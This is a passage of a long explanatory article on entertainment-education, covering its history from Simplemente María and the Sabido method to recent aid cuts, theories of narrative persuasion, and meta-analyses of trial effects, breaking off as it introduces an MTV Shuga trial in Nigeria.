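# AI-generated prosocial persuasion and the ethics of entertainment-education

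## What entertainment-education is

Entertainment-education is entertainment designed to change what an audience knows, believes or does about a social or health issue. Practitioners also call it edutainment. Most of it has been radio and television soap operas in Latin America, Africa and Asia, on subjects such as contraception, HIV, literacy and the treatment of girls. Governments, aid agencies and charities have often paid for it.

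*Jasoos Vijay* (Detective Vijay) is a good example of entertainment-education. India's national television network, Doordarshan, broadcast the serial from June 2002 to April 2003. Its makers wanted to raise awareness of HIV and weaken the stigma around it. In one story, a city family hires the detective to check the background of a village woman they want their son to marry. He finds that she is missing, and then her body turns up in the village well. Someone killed her because of her ties to a childhood friend who had HIV and whom the village had cast out. Each episode ended on a cliffhanger, after which the film actor Om Puri reviewed the plot and asked viewers to write in with the answer to a question. The show received about a thousand letters and emails a week.

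The Indian government's AIDS agency, the public broadcaster and the BBC World Service Trust (the charity now called BBC Media Action) ran the project together, with money from the British aid ministry. *The Status of Entertainment-Education Worldwide* (Singhal and Rogers, 2004) puts the regular audience at 125 million. It also cites an estimate that 5.6 million viewers in five northern states had changed their behaviour for the better within four months, at five US cents per person. That estimate came from the BBC trust itself and relies on viewers' own reports, so it is weak evidence of an effect, though it does show that the sponsors thought they were paying for behaviour change.

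Many ordinary dramas have a moral, but in entertainment-education the lesson is chosen before there is a plot, and researchers later try to measure whether the audience took it in. Research takes roughly a tenth of a typical project's budget, according to Singhal and Rogers. A public service announcement also starts from a lesson, but it is a short, overt message that interrupts the programme, whereas entertainment-education puts the message inside the story that people tuned in for.

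Advertising is harder to distinguish from entertainment-education, since advertisers also use stories and pay to have products appear in them. The usual distinction is that entertainment-education serves the viewer or society rather than the seller, but the same script can include both. The writers of *Apwe Plezi*, a family-planning serial on St Lucian radio, included a new brand of condom called Catapult in the story, partly so that researchers could trace who had heard the message.

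Propaganda is the most awkward comparison for entertainment-education, because both fix the message in advance, work through feeling and often have government clients. Defenders of entertainment-education reply that its messages are true and prosocial, meaning that they promote conduct which the makers, or most members of a society, regard as desirable. But this defence rests on the content and the motive, so a viewer who rejects the content has no reason to accept the defence. Singhal and Rogers (2001), in *The Entertainment-Education Strategy in Communication Campaigns*, concede that the ethics of a serial depend in part on who decides what counts as prosocial.

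*Jasoos Vijay* was education-first, meaning that its sponsors commissioned a story in order to persuade. Entertainment-first stories are made to entertain, though they may also persuade. What the trade calls social merchandising falls between the two: a commercial show deliberately works a health theme into its existing plot. Singhal (2007) reports in *Popular Media and Social Change* that when a character in the American soap *The Bold and the Beautiful* learned he had HIV, in August 2001, calls to the US government's AIDS hotline rose within the hour to many times their level in the hour before.

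### Farmers, seamstresses and Mexican television

The first broadcasters to try entertainment-education on a large scale used it to teach farming. Australia's public broadcaster launched a radio serial called *The Lawsons* in 1944 to spread new agricultural methods. The BBC followed in 1951 with *The Archers*, which combined advice on planting, pests and animal disease with a story of country life and is still on the air. Brown and Singhal (1999) report in *Entertainment-Education Media Strategies for Social Change* that two out of three British adults listened regularly at its peak in 1955. The serial may have played an important part in making British agriculture efficient, as they claim, but farmers in those years were also buying tractors and receiving subsidies, so the rise in national output doesn't show how much the programme contributed.

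Television producers discovered entertainment-education by accident with *Simplemente María* (Simply María), a Peruvian telenovela, or Latin American soap opera, that began in 1969 and ran for 21 months. María moves from the Andes to the city, works as a maid and attends evening literacy classes taught by Esteban. When she becomes pregnant, her employers dismiss her. Esteban's mother then teaches her to sew, and María rises from seamstress to head of a fashion house in Paris. She marries Esteban in the 225th episode. About 10,000 people, many with gifts, gathered outside the Lima church where the crew filmed the wedding.

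The producers only wanted a profitable show. Yet wherever it aired, maids asked their employers for evenings off to attend literacy classes, and enrolment in sewing courses and sales of Singer sewing machines, the brand María used, rose. Singer bought advertising time during the broadcasts, made more than $20 million in Latin America with the serial's help, and gave the lead actress a small gold sewing machine.

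These effects are the field's founding evidence, but their causes are a little less clear than the usual account suggests. Peru's military government set up special literacy classes for maids in response to the show's popularity, and Mexico began a national literacy campaign, so some of the extra pupils may have enrolled because more classes were available. The clearest gains went to a sewing machine manufacturer, so a story that draws people to literacy classes can evidently also sell products, whether or not anyone planned it.

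Miguel Sabido, a writer, producer and director at the Mexican network Televisa, saw this happen and set out to get similar results on purpose. He analysed the serial to see why it had worked and combined his findings with the research of the psychologist Albert Bandura, who had shown that children copy behaviour they see on film. Between 1975 and 1982 Sabido made seven telenovelas with a social aim. *Ven Conmigo* (Come with Me) promoted adult education, *Acompáñame* (Accompany Me) promoted family planning, and later ones covered responsible parenthood, teenage sexuality and the status of women. They drew audiences as large as those of Televisa's other soaps, which is largely why others copied them. *Reconstructing the Story of 'Simplemente María'* (Singhal, Obregon and Rogers, 1994) counts Sabido's strategy among the "serendipitous effects" of the Peruvian show.

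### The Sabido method

Sabido's procedure begins with a moral framework, which the team draws up before anyone writes a scene. The framework is a short statement of principle taken from the country's constitution, its statutes or a United Nations declaration the country has signed. If the constitution promises all citizens an equal opportunity for personal and professional development, for example, the team has a basis for a drama about women's equality.

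The team then derives a values grid from the framework and from research among the intended audience. The grid is a list of paired statements, such as "It is good to send a daughter to school" and "It is bad to keep a daughter at home", that specifies which behaviour the serial will encourage and discourage. Officials from the government, the churches and the broadcaster sign it. For *Acompáñame*, a serial about contraception in a Catholic country, Sabido asked Church leaders to help write the grid. The signatures protect the project politically, because a bishop who helped draft the values cannot easily denounce them later. They also hold the writers to the agreed lesson as the plot develops.

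Writers base the characters on the grid. The Communication Initiative's *Sabido Methodology* describes three types: positive characters who hold the approved values, negative ones who hold the opposite values, and transitional ones who begin undecided and end up as positive models. In a serial on girls' schooling, the positive character might be a grandmother who saves for school fees, the negative one an uncle who is arranging an early marriage, and the transitional one the girl's father, whom both try to persuade. The transitional character matters most for persuading viewers, because he has the doubts that the makers expect their audience to have, and viewers watch him overcome them over many months.

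The writers then show the consequences of the characters' behaviour. Likeable characters who do what the writers approve of prosper, as Martha, the heroine of *Acompáñame*, does after she visits a family-planning clinic. Disagreeable characters who do the opposite suffer for it, as one in *Ven Conmigo* does after refusing to enrol in a literacy class. The method depends on viewers judging the characters as the writers did, and some do not. In *Hum Log* (We People), an Indian serial of 1984–85 on Sabido's pattern, the writers intended Bhagwanti, a self-denying wife and mother, as a warning about the position of women, but some women named her as the character most worth imitating. Singhal and Rogers say that such viewers are usually a very small part of the audience.

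The epilogue comes last. A well-known actor or other public figure steps outside the story, restates the issue and tells viewers what they can do about it, ideally by pointing to a service that exists. After an episode of *Hum Log* in which a policeman loses his sight saving a child from a bomb, a film star asked viewers to sign eye-donation cards. About 200,000 people signed eye and organ donation cards within two weeks. The makers address the audience directly only in the epilogue, where the lesson is hard to miss.

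When a serial directs viewers to a real service, its makers can count the people who use it, but such counts have settled little about the serial's effect. During the run of *Ven Conmigo*, 839,943 people enrolled in adult literacy classes in Mexico, which Singhal gives as nine times the previous year's figure. The Communication Initiative reports a 63 per cent increase, to over 800,000. The two accounts agree on how many enrolled but imply very different starting points, about 93,000 people from Singhal's figures and about half a million from the Communication Initiative's. Neither includes an estimate of how many would have enrolled without the serial, and the government was also promoting the same classes through its national plan.

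To measure a drama's effect, researchers compare people who saw it with similar people who did not. They usually report the result as a standardised effect, which is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of the outcome, a measure of how much individuals ordinarily differ from one another. This puts studies of different outcomes, such as condom use and school attendance, on one scale. An effect of 0.2, for example, means that the average viewer is a fifth of a standard deviation above the average non-viewer, or ahead of about 58 per cent of non-viewers if the outcome follows a bell curve.

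### The organisations and their money

By 2004 Singhal and Rogers had counted more than 200 projects since the mid-1980s. A few organisations account for many of them. Population Communications International, a New York charity, helped bring Sabido's method to India, Kenya and Tanzania. The Center for Communication Programs at Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore has launched dozens of dramas and songs with family-planning and health messages. Population Media Center, a charity in Vermont, makes serials modelled on Sabido's, and BBC Media Action makes dramas and trains journalists. Garth Japhet, a doctor, founded Soul City in South Africa in 1992. In one of its television plots, neighbours banged pots outside the house of a man who was beating his wife, and people in several communities later did the same.

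Soul City is unusual in having published its costs. Around 2000, one year's campaign cost $3.5 million, which covered 13 television episodes, 60 radio episodes in eight languages, 2.25 million booklets and marketing. The South African government, foreign donors, private companies and the broadcasters each paid about a quarter. Few other programs have spread their funding so evenly, and many relied on foreign aid, especially from the United States Agency for International Development (USAID).

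In March 2025 the American government announced it was ending 83 per cent of USAID's programmes. Johns Hopkins lost more than $800 million in grants across three units, including the Center for Communication Programs. CBS News reported that the three units would lay off 1,975 people in 44 countries and another 247 in the United States. Radha Ranjan, a research officer at the Center, estimated in *Hopkins programs forced to close as Trump administration ends USAID grants* (The Johns Hopkins News-Letter, 2025) that the cuts had hit 90 to 95 per cent of the Center's work. The cuts stopped Breakthrough ACTION, a large project on malaria, family planning and nutrition, when it was almost finished, and kept its staff from publishing some of the findings.

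Some American funding has since resumed, but apparently not for storytelling. The Baltimore Banner reported in April 2026 that Jhpiego, a Johns Hopkins affiliate that works on maternal health, received over $352 million in the 2025 fiscal year, more than double its previous total. Most of it was for HIV programmes and medical care for pregnant women and children. The university received about $35 million, down by nearly three-quarters, and Jhpiego's grant terms do not allow it to pass money on to unrelated programmes.

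BBC Media Action came through the first months in better shape. Its *Annual Report and Accounts for the Year Ended 31 March 2025* (2025) shows income of £26.0 million, slightly up on the year before, of which USAID supplied £2.1 million, or about 8 per cent. Staff numbers fell from 506 to 469, though the charity had begun restructuring before the American cuts. It expects its income from governments to shrink because Britain and several other European countries are also cutting aid.

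Commercial television can also fund entertainment-education. Population Media Center's *2025 Year in Impact* (2025) lists among its highlights *Papás por Conveniencia* (Family of Convenience), a telenovela that the charity made with the broadcaster TelevisaUnivision and that drew more than six million viewers a night in Mexico City alone. Its themes were teenage pregnancy, sexually transmitted infections and sexual violence. Sabido had the same arrangement with the same network for *Ven Conmigo* half a century earlier. It suits countries with a rich advertising market much better than Niger or Liberia, where the charity's recent serials aired on radio.

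The cuts have also damaged the services these stories send people to, and an epilogue that directs listeners to a clinic is of little use if the clinic has closed. More than 95 per cent of Population Media Center's programming concerns family planning, reproductive health and relations between the sexes. Michigan Public (2026) reports that rural clinics closed and pills and contraceptive implants ran short after the United States withdrew from family planning in 41 countries.

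### What cheap production changes

Until recently, only people with substantial funding and institutional support could make a serial of this kind. Soul City spent 18 months on each annual cycle and needed a government, donors, companies and broadcasters to agree on it. Sabido needed a network's prime-time slot as well as his signatures. Only the signatures were intended as a check on the message, but the need for money and airtime also limited what could be broadcast, since a sponsor whose cause offended the ministry, the church and the broadcaster together was unlikely to get a hundred episodes made and shown.

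Generative AI, software that produces text, voices, pictures and video, removes much of that expense. Organisations that have just lost their grants have a reason to use it, and a health ministry could afford a separate drama for every district and dialect. A political party, a sect, a drug company or one person with a laptop could do the same without a values grid or anyone's signature.

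## How a story is supposed to change beliefs and behaviour

Anyone who commissions a drama instead of a leaflet relies on some theory of how stories change people. Researchers have proposed several, which differ on what happens in the viewer's mind, and it helps to apply them all to one storyline. In an episode of *The OC*, an American teen drama of the 2000s, a high-school student, Ryan, discovers that his ex-girlfriend Theresa is pregnant and that he is probably the father. Both regret letting it happen, and the episode shows what they will lose in money, schooling and friendships. Moyer-Gusé and Nabi, in *Explaining the Effects of Narrative in an Entertainment Television Program* (2010), used this episode to test some of the theories on students.

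Imagine a 19-year-old viewer who sometimes has sex without contraception. He knows how pregnancy happens but thinks of it as something that happens to other people, and he changes the channel when a health advertisement comes on.

### Learning from Ryan's mistake

The oldest of these theories is Bandura's social cognitive theory, which Sabido drew on for his serials. Its central claim is that people learn by watching what others do and what happens to them afterwards. A viewer who sees Ryan suffer for taking a risk expects worse consequences from taking the same risk himself. If a character the viewer liked had used contraception and prospered, the viewer would have had an example to copy. The lesson should be stronger if the viewer feels similar to the character.

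He must also want to act on the lesson and be able to. Self-efficacy is Bandura's term for a person's belief that he can carry out a particular action. Ryan's misery may frighten the viewer without showing him how to raise the subject of condoms with a girlfriend. For that he needs to watch someone with the same doubts manage it, and Sabido's transitional characters are meant to provide that example. According to a page on Bandura's website, the serials run for hundreds of episodes so that viewers can form emotional bonds with characters who change at a believable pace. Little of this can happen in one episode of *The OC*.

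In *Social Cognitive Theory of Mass Communication* (2001), Bandura calls this learning from the screen the "direct pathway". He also describes a socially mediated pathway, in which the programme connects people to social networks and local settings that offer encouragement and continuing guidance. If the episode prompted the viewer to visit a clinic, the nurse there might do more to change his habits than Ryan did. An epilogue that gives a clinic's address is an attempt to use this second pathway.

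Social cognitive theory explains fairly well how a willing viewer learns, but it is less helpful in explaining why someone who dislikes health messages would accept one from a drama. Later theorists concentrated on that problem.

### Getting absorbed

In 2000 the psychologists Melanie Green and Timothy Brock proposed that stories persuade through transportation, a state in which a story's events absorb the reader's attention and feelings. They tested the idea with "Murder in the Mall", a story in which a psychiatric patient kills a little girl called Katie. According to OnFiction (2014), a blog on the psychology of fiction, their questionnaire had eleven general items, such as whether the reader felt mentally involved, and four about images from the story, such as a vivid picture of Katie. Readers with higher scores held more beliefs that fitted the story and thought better of its protagonists.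 They also picked out fewer false notes in the text, which suggests that they were reading less critically. The University of Cambridge's *The Problem of Evidence (2)* points out that the story need not be fiction.

For the student watching *The OC*, transportation would mean forgetting the room he is in and worrying about what Theresa will do. In restating the theory, Green and Appel (2024) say that this state involves thought, feeling and mental imagery, and that it may reduce resistance to persuasion. But if absorbed readers tend to agree with a story, that could also be because people who already agree with it get absorbed more easily.

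Viewers can be absorbed in a story, which researchers call transportation, without taking any character's side. In identification, a viewer imagines being a particular character and for a while feels that character's fear and wants what the character wants. *Does the Story Matter?* (Devasia, Zhao and Lee, 2025) quotes the communication researcher Jonathan Cohen's definition, in which "increasing loss of self-awareness" gives way to a heightened connection with a character. Cohen and a colleague later altered transportation and identification separately. Telling viewers the plot beforehand affected only their transportation, while giving them flattering or unflattering background on a character affected only their identification.

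Parasocial attachment is a one-sided bond with a character or performer. The viewer comes to feel that he knows Ryan as he knows a friend, without imagining that he is Ryan. People also form such bonds with newsreaders and talk-show hosts.

### Why the viewer might resist less

Slater and Rouner (2002), in *Entertainment-Education and Elaboration Likelihood*, used absorption in a story to explain how a drama can persuade an unwilling audience. They started from the elaboration likelihood model, an established theory of persuasion in which people examine a message closely only when they have both the motive and the ability to do so. A student has a motive to examine a health advertisement that tells him to use condoms every time, and he thinks that the risk is exaggerated or that he is careful enough. Psychologists call this counterarguing, which means thinking of objections to a message while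 receiving it.

In Slater and Rouner's extended elaboration likelihood model, a drama weakens both the motive and the ability to object to its lesson. The student's mind is on Ryan and Theresa, and he would have to step out of a story he is enjoying to object. According to Devasia and colleagues, Slater and Rouner even argued that transportation and counterarguing exclude each other, so a viewer who is thinking of objections cannot be fully absorbed.

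Emily Moyer-Gusé's 2008 entertainment overcoming resistance model adds other forms of resistance. One is reactance, the irritation people feel when someone seems to be limiting their freedom, and the urge to reassert that freedom. A drama should provoke less reactance because it doesn't look like an attempt to persuade, and because a character who feels like a friend lacks the authority of a doctor or a ministry.

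Another is avoidance. The student turns off the advertisement but keeps watching *The OC*, so the message at least reaches him. The model also covers perceived invulnerability, his belief that pregnancy only happens to other people. He already knows the facts about conception, so repeating them would not help. But if he identifies with Ryan, he imagines going through the experience himself and may begin to think it could happen to him.

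### The test with *The OC*

Moyer-Gusé and Nabi randomly assigned 367 American undergraduates, 77 per cent of them women, to watch either the drama or a news-style programme about real teenage parents. A campaign against teenage pregnancy had made the news-style programme for schools. Both lasted about half an hour and made the same point about the negative consequences of early parenthood. The students watched in small groups in a room furnished like a living room, then filled in one questionnaire straight afterwards and a second two weeks later.

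The drama did hide its message. On a scale from 1 (made to entertain) to 7 (made to persuade), students gave it an average of 2.75 and the news programme 6.29. But it had little effect on women's intention to use birth control, which rose from 6.09 to 6.23 on a seven-point scale, and the gain did not last. Men's intentions fell after the drama, so the imagined student might have ended up slightly less inclined to use birth control. Moyer-Gusé and Nabi point out that *The OC* was aimed mainly at a female audience.

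They then tested whether each feature was associated with less resistance among the students who had watched the drama. The numbers below are standardised coefficients, so 0.20 means that students who scored one standard deviation higher on a feature scored 0.20 standard deviations higher on the outcome, with the other features in the model held constant.

| Feature | Predicted result | What the students' answers showed |
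|---|---|---|
| Transportation | Less counterarguing | More counterarguing (0.20) |
| Identification | Less counterarguing | Less counterarguing (−0.18) |
| Identification | Greater sense of personal risk | No clear link at first (0.14), a greater sense of risk two weeks later (0.26) |
| Perceived similarity to the characters | Greater sense of personal risk | No clear link (−0.15 at first, −0.08 later) |
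| Parasocial attachment | Less reactance | Less reactance (−0.21) |
| Noticing an intent to persuade | More reactance | More reactance (0.17) |

Avoidance is missing because everyone had to watch.

The result for transportation contradicts Slater and Rouner, whose theory depends on absorbed viewers objecting less. Moyer-Gusé and Nabi suggest that these viewers may have been arguing with Ryan and Theresa about their choices, as they would with people they know, and the questionnaire did not measure this separately from arguing with the message. Without the adjustment for other features, counterarguing had a correlation of only 0.09 with transportation and −0.07 with identification, neither reliably different from zero. Transportation and identification overlapped heavily, and their opposite effects appear only when the model separates them, so neither result deserves much weight.

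Counterarguing also barely predicted what students intended to do, and the model fitted the data badly until the researchers removed counterarguing from it. By contrast, reactance and the sense of personal risk both predicted intentions immediately and two weeks later.

The news programme also produced the absorption and parasocial attachment that supposedly make stories special. Students were only marginally more absorbed in the drama, and they felt more attached to the real teenagers than to Ryan and Theresa.

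Almost all research on these processes has the same weakness: people's reactions to the story are not randomly assigned. This makes it hard to show mediation, meaning that the story lowers resistance and the lower resistance then changes the belief. Moyer-Gusé and Nabi randomly assigned students to watch *The OC*, but they could not assign students to become absorbed in it or grow fond of Ryan. Those who did may already have differed in sympathy, mood or experience. Attachment to the characters was unrelated to students' earlier intentions or use of birth control, which helps, but does not rule out every other difference.

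Ratcliff and Sun (2020), in *Overcoming resistance through narratives*, combined nine experiments and found that stories met slightly less resistance than plain messages, with a standardised effect of −0.21. Across 25 studies, people who were more engaged in a story also resisted it less, but the correlation was weak (−0.13). Even if that link is entirely causal, engagement accounts for under 2 per cent of the variation in resistance.

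Lower resistance may not always help the message. If absorption makes people examine claims less closely, it should make weak facts more persuasive and strong facts less so. *Strategic Storytelling* reports three experiments on how stories reduce counterarguing, and concludes that putting facts into a story can either strengthen or undermine them. Other trials also give these theories limited support, since stories have barely outperformed plain messages with the same content.

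### What the neighbours think

A drama might also work without changing the viewer's own opinion. The student could still dislike condoms but conclude from *The OC*, and from his friends' reactions to it, that people his age now expect each other to use them. He would then have learned a social norm, a shared idea of how people behave or should behave.

The best-known test of this route took place in Rwanda, where extremists from the Hutu majority led a genocide in 1994 that killed about three-quarters of the Tutsi minority in three months. A radio station helped incite it. Ten years later the charity LaBenevolencija launched *Musekeweya* (New Dawn), a radio soap opera about two neighbouring communities that fall into violence over land and government favours. Each community represented an ethnic group, since the censors would not have allowed the writers to name Hutus and Tutsis. A boy and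 a girl from opposite sides fall in love and start a youth movement for peace. Other characters explain the lessons outright, including a wise man who lectures community leaders on the sources of violence.

In *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media* (2009), Paluck studied 480 adults, 40 from each of 12 communities. She matched the communities in pairs and randomly assigned one of each pair to *Musekeweya* and the other to *Urunana* (Hand in Hand), a soap opera about reproductive health and AIDS. Every month for a year, research assistants visited each group and played four 20-minute episodes over local drinks. Because everyone listened to a drama in a group, any difference between the two conditions should come from the content. National radio was broadcasting *Musekeweya* at the same time, so Paluck asked the *Urunana* groups not to listen to it and promised them the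 cassettes at the end.

The drama did not convince listeners of its lessons. They were no more likely than the health groups to believe that violence builds up gradually, that bystanders share responsibility or that marriage between groups contributes to peace. They were slightly less likely to believe that people can recover from trauma, the opposite of what the writers wanted.

Yet listeners to *Musekeweya* gave different answers about how people should behave. They were more willing to say that people should speak up when they disagree and talk about painful experiences, and that it is not naive to trust. Someone with a 50 per cent chance of telling their children to marry within their own group would have had about a 40 per cent chance after a year of listening to it.

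Paluck also watched what people did. At the farewell party her team gave each community a stereo and a set of cassettes, and two researchers discreetly noted how the group decided to share them. In the health groups, someone typically proposed handing everything to the local authority, the rest agreed and the discussion ended. People in the *Musekeweya* groups were more likely to object and suggest managing the equipment themselves. The researchers counted seven dissenting opinions across the six *Musekeweya* communities and one across the six health communities. These numbers are small, but the participants thought the research was over, so they had little reason to change their behaviour to please the team.

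Paluck concludes that the drama changed perceived norms and behaviour but not personal beliefs. Her evidence on behaviour is more convincing than her evidence on norms, because several of her norm questions were not about other people. One was about the advice respondents gave their own children, and another was about whether "we should keep quiet" when we disagree. Respondents could answer either from personal conviction. Both groups responded the same way to the statement that referred most plainly to the community, "There is mistrust in my community". A more cautious reading is that the drama changed what people said one ought to do, but not what they thought was true about violence and trauma.

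The listeners were absorbed in the story. They cried out when a character was beaten, clapped when the lovers met again and nicknamed neighbours after the characters. But they still disputed lessons that clashed with their own experience, so if absorption did shut out objections, it evidently did so only temporarily. One survivor disputed the message that violence builds up slowly, recalling that it "fell upon us like a sudden rain".

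Group listening may have mattered as much as the plot. Someone who hears a drama with 39 neighbours learns what they think of a character, as well as what the character thinks of marriage between groups. Paluck thinks this was probably part of the process but could not test it, because everyone listened in a group. She also could not tell whether new norms changed behaviour or whether people inferred the norms from seeing each other behave differently.

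Later experiments have mostly shown the reverse pattern. *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) pooled trials of film, television and radio stories and found standardised effects of about 0.3 on beliefs and on attitudes, but only 0.06 on perceived norms. Just eight studies measured norms, and the margin of error runs from −0.19 to 0.30, so stories may still work through norms. About half of the findings in the whole review come from laboratories, where viewers can rarely see how their neighbours react. Rwandans who had lived through the genocide also had far more reason to trust their own beliefs about it than most audiences have on most subjects.

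### An audience off its guard

These theories differ in whether a story can still work when the audience knows what its makers intend. In Bandura's theory, the student can learn from Ryan's mistake even if he knows that someone wrote the scene to teach him. The norms route is also compatible with openness and might benefit from it, because when everyone recognises a message, everyone knows the others have heard it.

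The resistance theories depend much more on the audience not noticing the persuasion. In Slater and Rouner's model, viewers accept the lesson partly because they are too absorbed to examine it, and in Moyer-Gusé's, they feel no pressure partly because they take the programme for entertainment. In *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effects of Entertainment-Education interventions*, Doré, Rebitschek and colleagues (2025) say both models posit "a more subliminal influence" than ordinary health messages have. Later sections discuss whether it is wrong to influence people this way.

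In the *OC* experiment, viewers who saw the drama as an attempt to persuade reported more reactance, whereas noticing the news programme's purpose made no clear difference. Moyer-Gusé and Nabi infer that people mind a disguised attempt more than an open one. But nearly everyone recognised the news programme's purpose, so there was little variation to measure, and the programme provoked more reactance overall than the drama. For audiences prone to reactance, their advice is to "keep perceived persuasive intent low". A producer who followed this advice would have a reason to hide a drama's purpose from the people most likely to object.

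## What trials of educational dramas have found

In October 2025 Rahmani and colleagues published the largest meta-analysis of this research so far, which pooled 377 separate findings from 77 experiments on 24,380 people. In each experiment, researchers randomly assigned some participants to a film, television or radio story. The other participants got nothing or an unrelated programme in 63 experiments, and a plain message with the same content in the other 14. The topics range from cancer screening to prejudice against migrant workers. Nearly three-quarters of the papers come from the United States, and the team stopped searching for studies in 2020.

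Compared with no programme or an unrelated one, stories shifted attitudes towards the message by 0.276 standard deviations, beliefs by 0.316, intentions by 0.299 and behaviour by 0.21. None of these effects is likely to be due to chance. But the 95 per cent confidence interval for behaviour runs from 0.008 to 0.411, so the true average effect could be almost nothing or about twice the estimate.

If 40 per cent of the young adults in a town get tested for HIV, an effect of 0.21 would raise that to about 48 per cent. This assumes that people's inclinations to get tested follow a bell curve, that people go once their inclination passes a certain threshold, and that the drama raises everyone's inclination by 0.21 standard deviations. The threshold would start about 0.25 standard deviations above the average inclination, and the drama would reduce that gap to 0.04. The gain depends on the starting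 point. If only 5 per cent got tested to begin with, the same drama would raise the figure to between 7 and 8 per cent.

Most health campaigns would be delighted with eight extra people in every hundred. There are several reasons to expect fewer.

### Smaller effects outside the laboratory

The average effect differs a lot depending on where people watched. With all outcomes combined, Rahmani and colleagues put it at 0.322 in laboratories and 0.276 online, but only 0.112 in the field, with an interval of −0.080 to 0.303, which includes zero. An effect of 0.112 would raise the town's testing rate from 40 to about 44 per cent. The field estimate is imprecise, but it is probably a better guide than 0.21 for a health ministry, which has to reach people in the field.

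Effects also fade, though the pooled averages only partly show this. Experiments that questioned people straight after the story had an average effect of 0.268, and those that waited between a week and two years had one of 0.199, a difference small enough to be chance. These averages compare different experiments with different stories. When researchers went back to the same people more than once, the effect nearly always shrank. For *A Radio Drama's Effects on Attitudes Toward Early and Forced Marriage*, Green (2023) and his co-authors invited 1,200 Tanzanian villagers to hear either a two-hour drama or a placebo. The drama had sizeable effects on attitudes to forced marriage two weeks later, and smaller effects remained after another 15 months.

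One coding rule in the meta-analysis may push the averages up. When it was unclear which way a story should move its audience, Rahmani and colleagues recorded the size of the effect but not its direction, so even pure noise could never count as a negative effect. They do not say how many findings this affected. On the other hand, small experiments tend to report larger effects than big ones when journals reject disappointing results, and the meta-analysis did not find that pattern.

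Stories commissioned to persuade did no better than stories made to entertain, with average effects of 0.233 and 0.241 respectively. Researchers mostly tested the commissioned stories in the field and the entertainment stories in the laboratory, where effects are larger, so the comparison may overstate how persuasive the entertainment stories are. The entertainment group also includes effects that nobody would commission a story to produce. The supplement by Rahmani and colleagues lists experiments in which Belgian researchers tested whether an episode of *The X-Files* made viewers more inclined to believe in conspiracies, and Dutch researchers tested whether films full of drinking made young men drink more.

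A commissioned drama can have unwanted effects too. *Ruka Juu*, a Tanzanian television series about six entrepreneurs, was meant to interest young people in starting businesses. Researchers encouraged students at some of 43 secondary schools to watch it and students at the others to watch a film shown at the same time. The series made viewers more interested in business, but it also discouraged them from investing in their schooling.

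### Health dramas and their comparison groups

Doré and colleagues pooled 39 controlled studies of health dramas and similar programmes, found through a search that ran to January 2024. The two reviews include some of the same experiments, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

| Outcome | Rahmani and colleagues, all topics | Doré and colleagues, health only |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Not separated from beliefs | 0.48 |
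| Beliefs | 0.316 | Not measured |
| Confidence in being able to act (self-efficacy) | Not measured | 0.40 |
| Attitudes | 0.276 | 0.18 |
| Intentions | 0.299 | 0.17 |
| Behaviour | 0.21 | 0.16 |

On these figures, health dramas are much better at teaching people than at changing what they do. But the knowledge result depends on leaving out an experiment in which 627 Americans saw either clips from the pandemic film *Contagion* or an informational message about influenza. The informational message did better. With that experiment included, the effect on knowledge falls to 0.20 and the overall effect to 0.15, and neither differs reliably from zero.

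Doré and colleagues dropped the *Contagion* experiment because a statistical test marked it as an outlier. They applied the test even-handedly, also dropping an unusually favourable study of intentions, which cut the effect on intentions from 0.30 to 0.17. But an extreme result is not necessarily wrong, and the *Contagion* experiment was one of the few that compared a story with a competent plain message.

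The overall effect was 0.60 when comparison groups got nothing, but only 0.19 when they got something, such as a leaflet or another programme. Much of drama's apparent effect may therefore come from giving people any attention at all, or from asking them questions just after they have heard the approved answers. Only four of the 39 studies used an objective measure. The rest relied on participants' reports about themselves, and the participants generally knew what they had watched.

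Doré and colleagues also scored each study's risk of bias from 0 (best) to 18 (worst). The average was 5.4 and the worst score was 11, with the lack of blinding as the main weakness. They take the lopsided spread of results as a possible sign of publication bias. However, more studies had results below the average than above it, and suppressing disappointing results usually produces the opposite pattern.

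The kind of behaviour matters as well. Programmes about preventing illness had an average effect of 0.32 and those about detecting it 0.15, while those about giving up a habit had none (−0.01). Similarly, Rahmani and colleagues cite a trial with 300 low-income African American smokers as an example of a story that had no effect. Half the smokers received a DVD in which current and former smokers talked about quitting, and half received five short health lectures.

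Dramas about safer sex show the same gap between learning and persuasion. *The effectiveness of using entertainment education narratives to promote safer sexual behaviors of youth* (Orozco-Olvera, Shen and Cluver, 2019), a review of trials with young people, found a clear gain in knowledge, none in attitudes, and small improvements in some behaviours, such as getting tested for infections. If that is right, a drama can change what some people do without changing their opinions, perhaps because they already approved of testing but had not got round to it.

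### Stories against plain messages

A sponsor who has already decided to communicate a message needs to know whether a drama will work better than a leaflet or a talk by a doctor. Only 14 experiments in the meta-analysis tested this directly. In one, researchers in Los Angeles mailed 774 women an 11-minute film about cervical cancer. Some women received a story, and others received an interview with a doctor that contained the same facts.

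Across the 14 experiments, Rahmani and colleagues estimated the advantage of stories over plain messages at 0.231, with an interval from −0.133 to 0.595. The data are therefore also compatible with no advantage or a small disadvantage. Most of the apparent advantage comes from attitudes, where the difference was 0.444 but the interval, from −0.541 to 1.429, rules out very little. The difference was 0.008 for beliefs, 0.107 for intentions and 0.142 for behaviour. Fourteen experiments are too few to show that stories and plain messages work equally well, but a very large advantage should have shown up by now, so the strongest claims for stories look doubtful.

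A large trial in northern Nigeria tested what stories add to a health message that is already good. In Bauchi State, health workers visited pregnant women and their husbands every two months to discuss danger signs, heavy work, domestic violence and the care of small children. In three districts they also played soap-opera scenes of about four minutes each on a phone, with local actors speaking Hausa, while in three others they only talked. *Added value of video edutainment on android handsets in home visits* (Ansari, Omer and colleagues, 2024) reports on more than 36,000 households.

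The visits had improved health, but adding the videos made no detectable difference to most outcomes. Women who saw them were more likely to discuss the pregnancy often with their husbands (48 per cent against 29), and their husbands knew more about treating diarrhoea. However, 53 per cent of women in the video districts could name three danger signs in pregnancy, against 68 per cent in the others. That gap could be due to chance, because there were only three districts on each side and those with videos had many more remote villages. The trial could easily have missed a modest benefit for the same reason. Ansari and colleagues suggest that the videos added little because the conversations were already good. The health workers thought the videos had helped.

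### MTV Shuga in Nigeria

The best evidence that a drama can change sexual health comes from a trial of *MTV Shuga*, a television series about young Africans, sex and HIV. In *The Entertaining Way to Behavioral Change*, Banerjee, La Ferrara and Orozco Olvera (2019) randomly assigned about 5,000 young people in Nigerian cities to see either *Shuga* or a series with no educational aim. The *Shuga* groups watched eight 22-minute episodes over two screenings.

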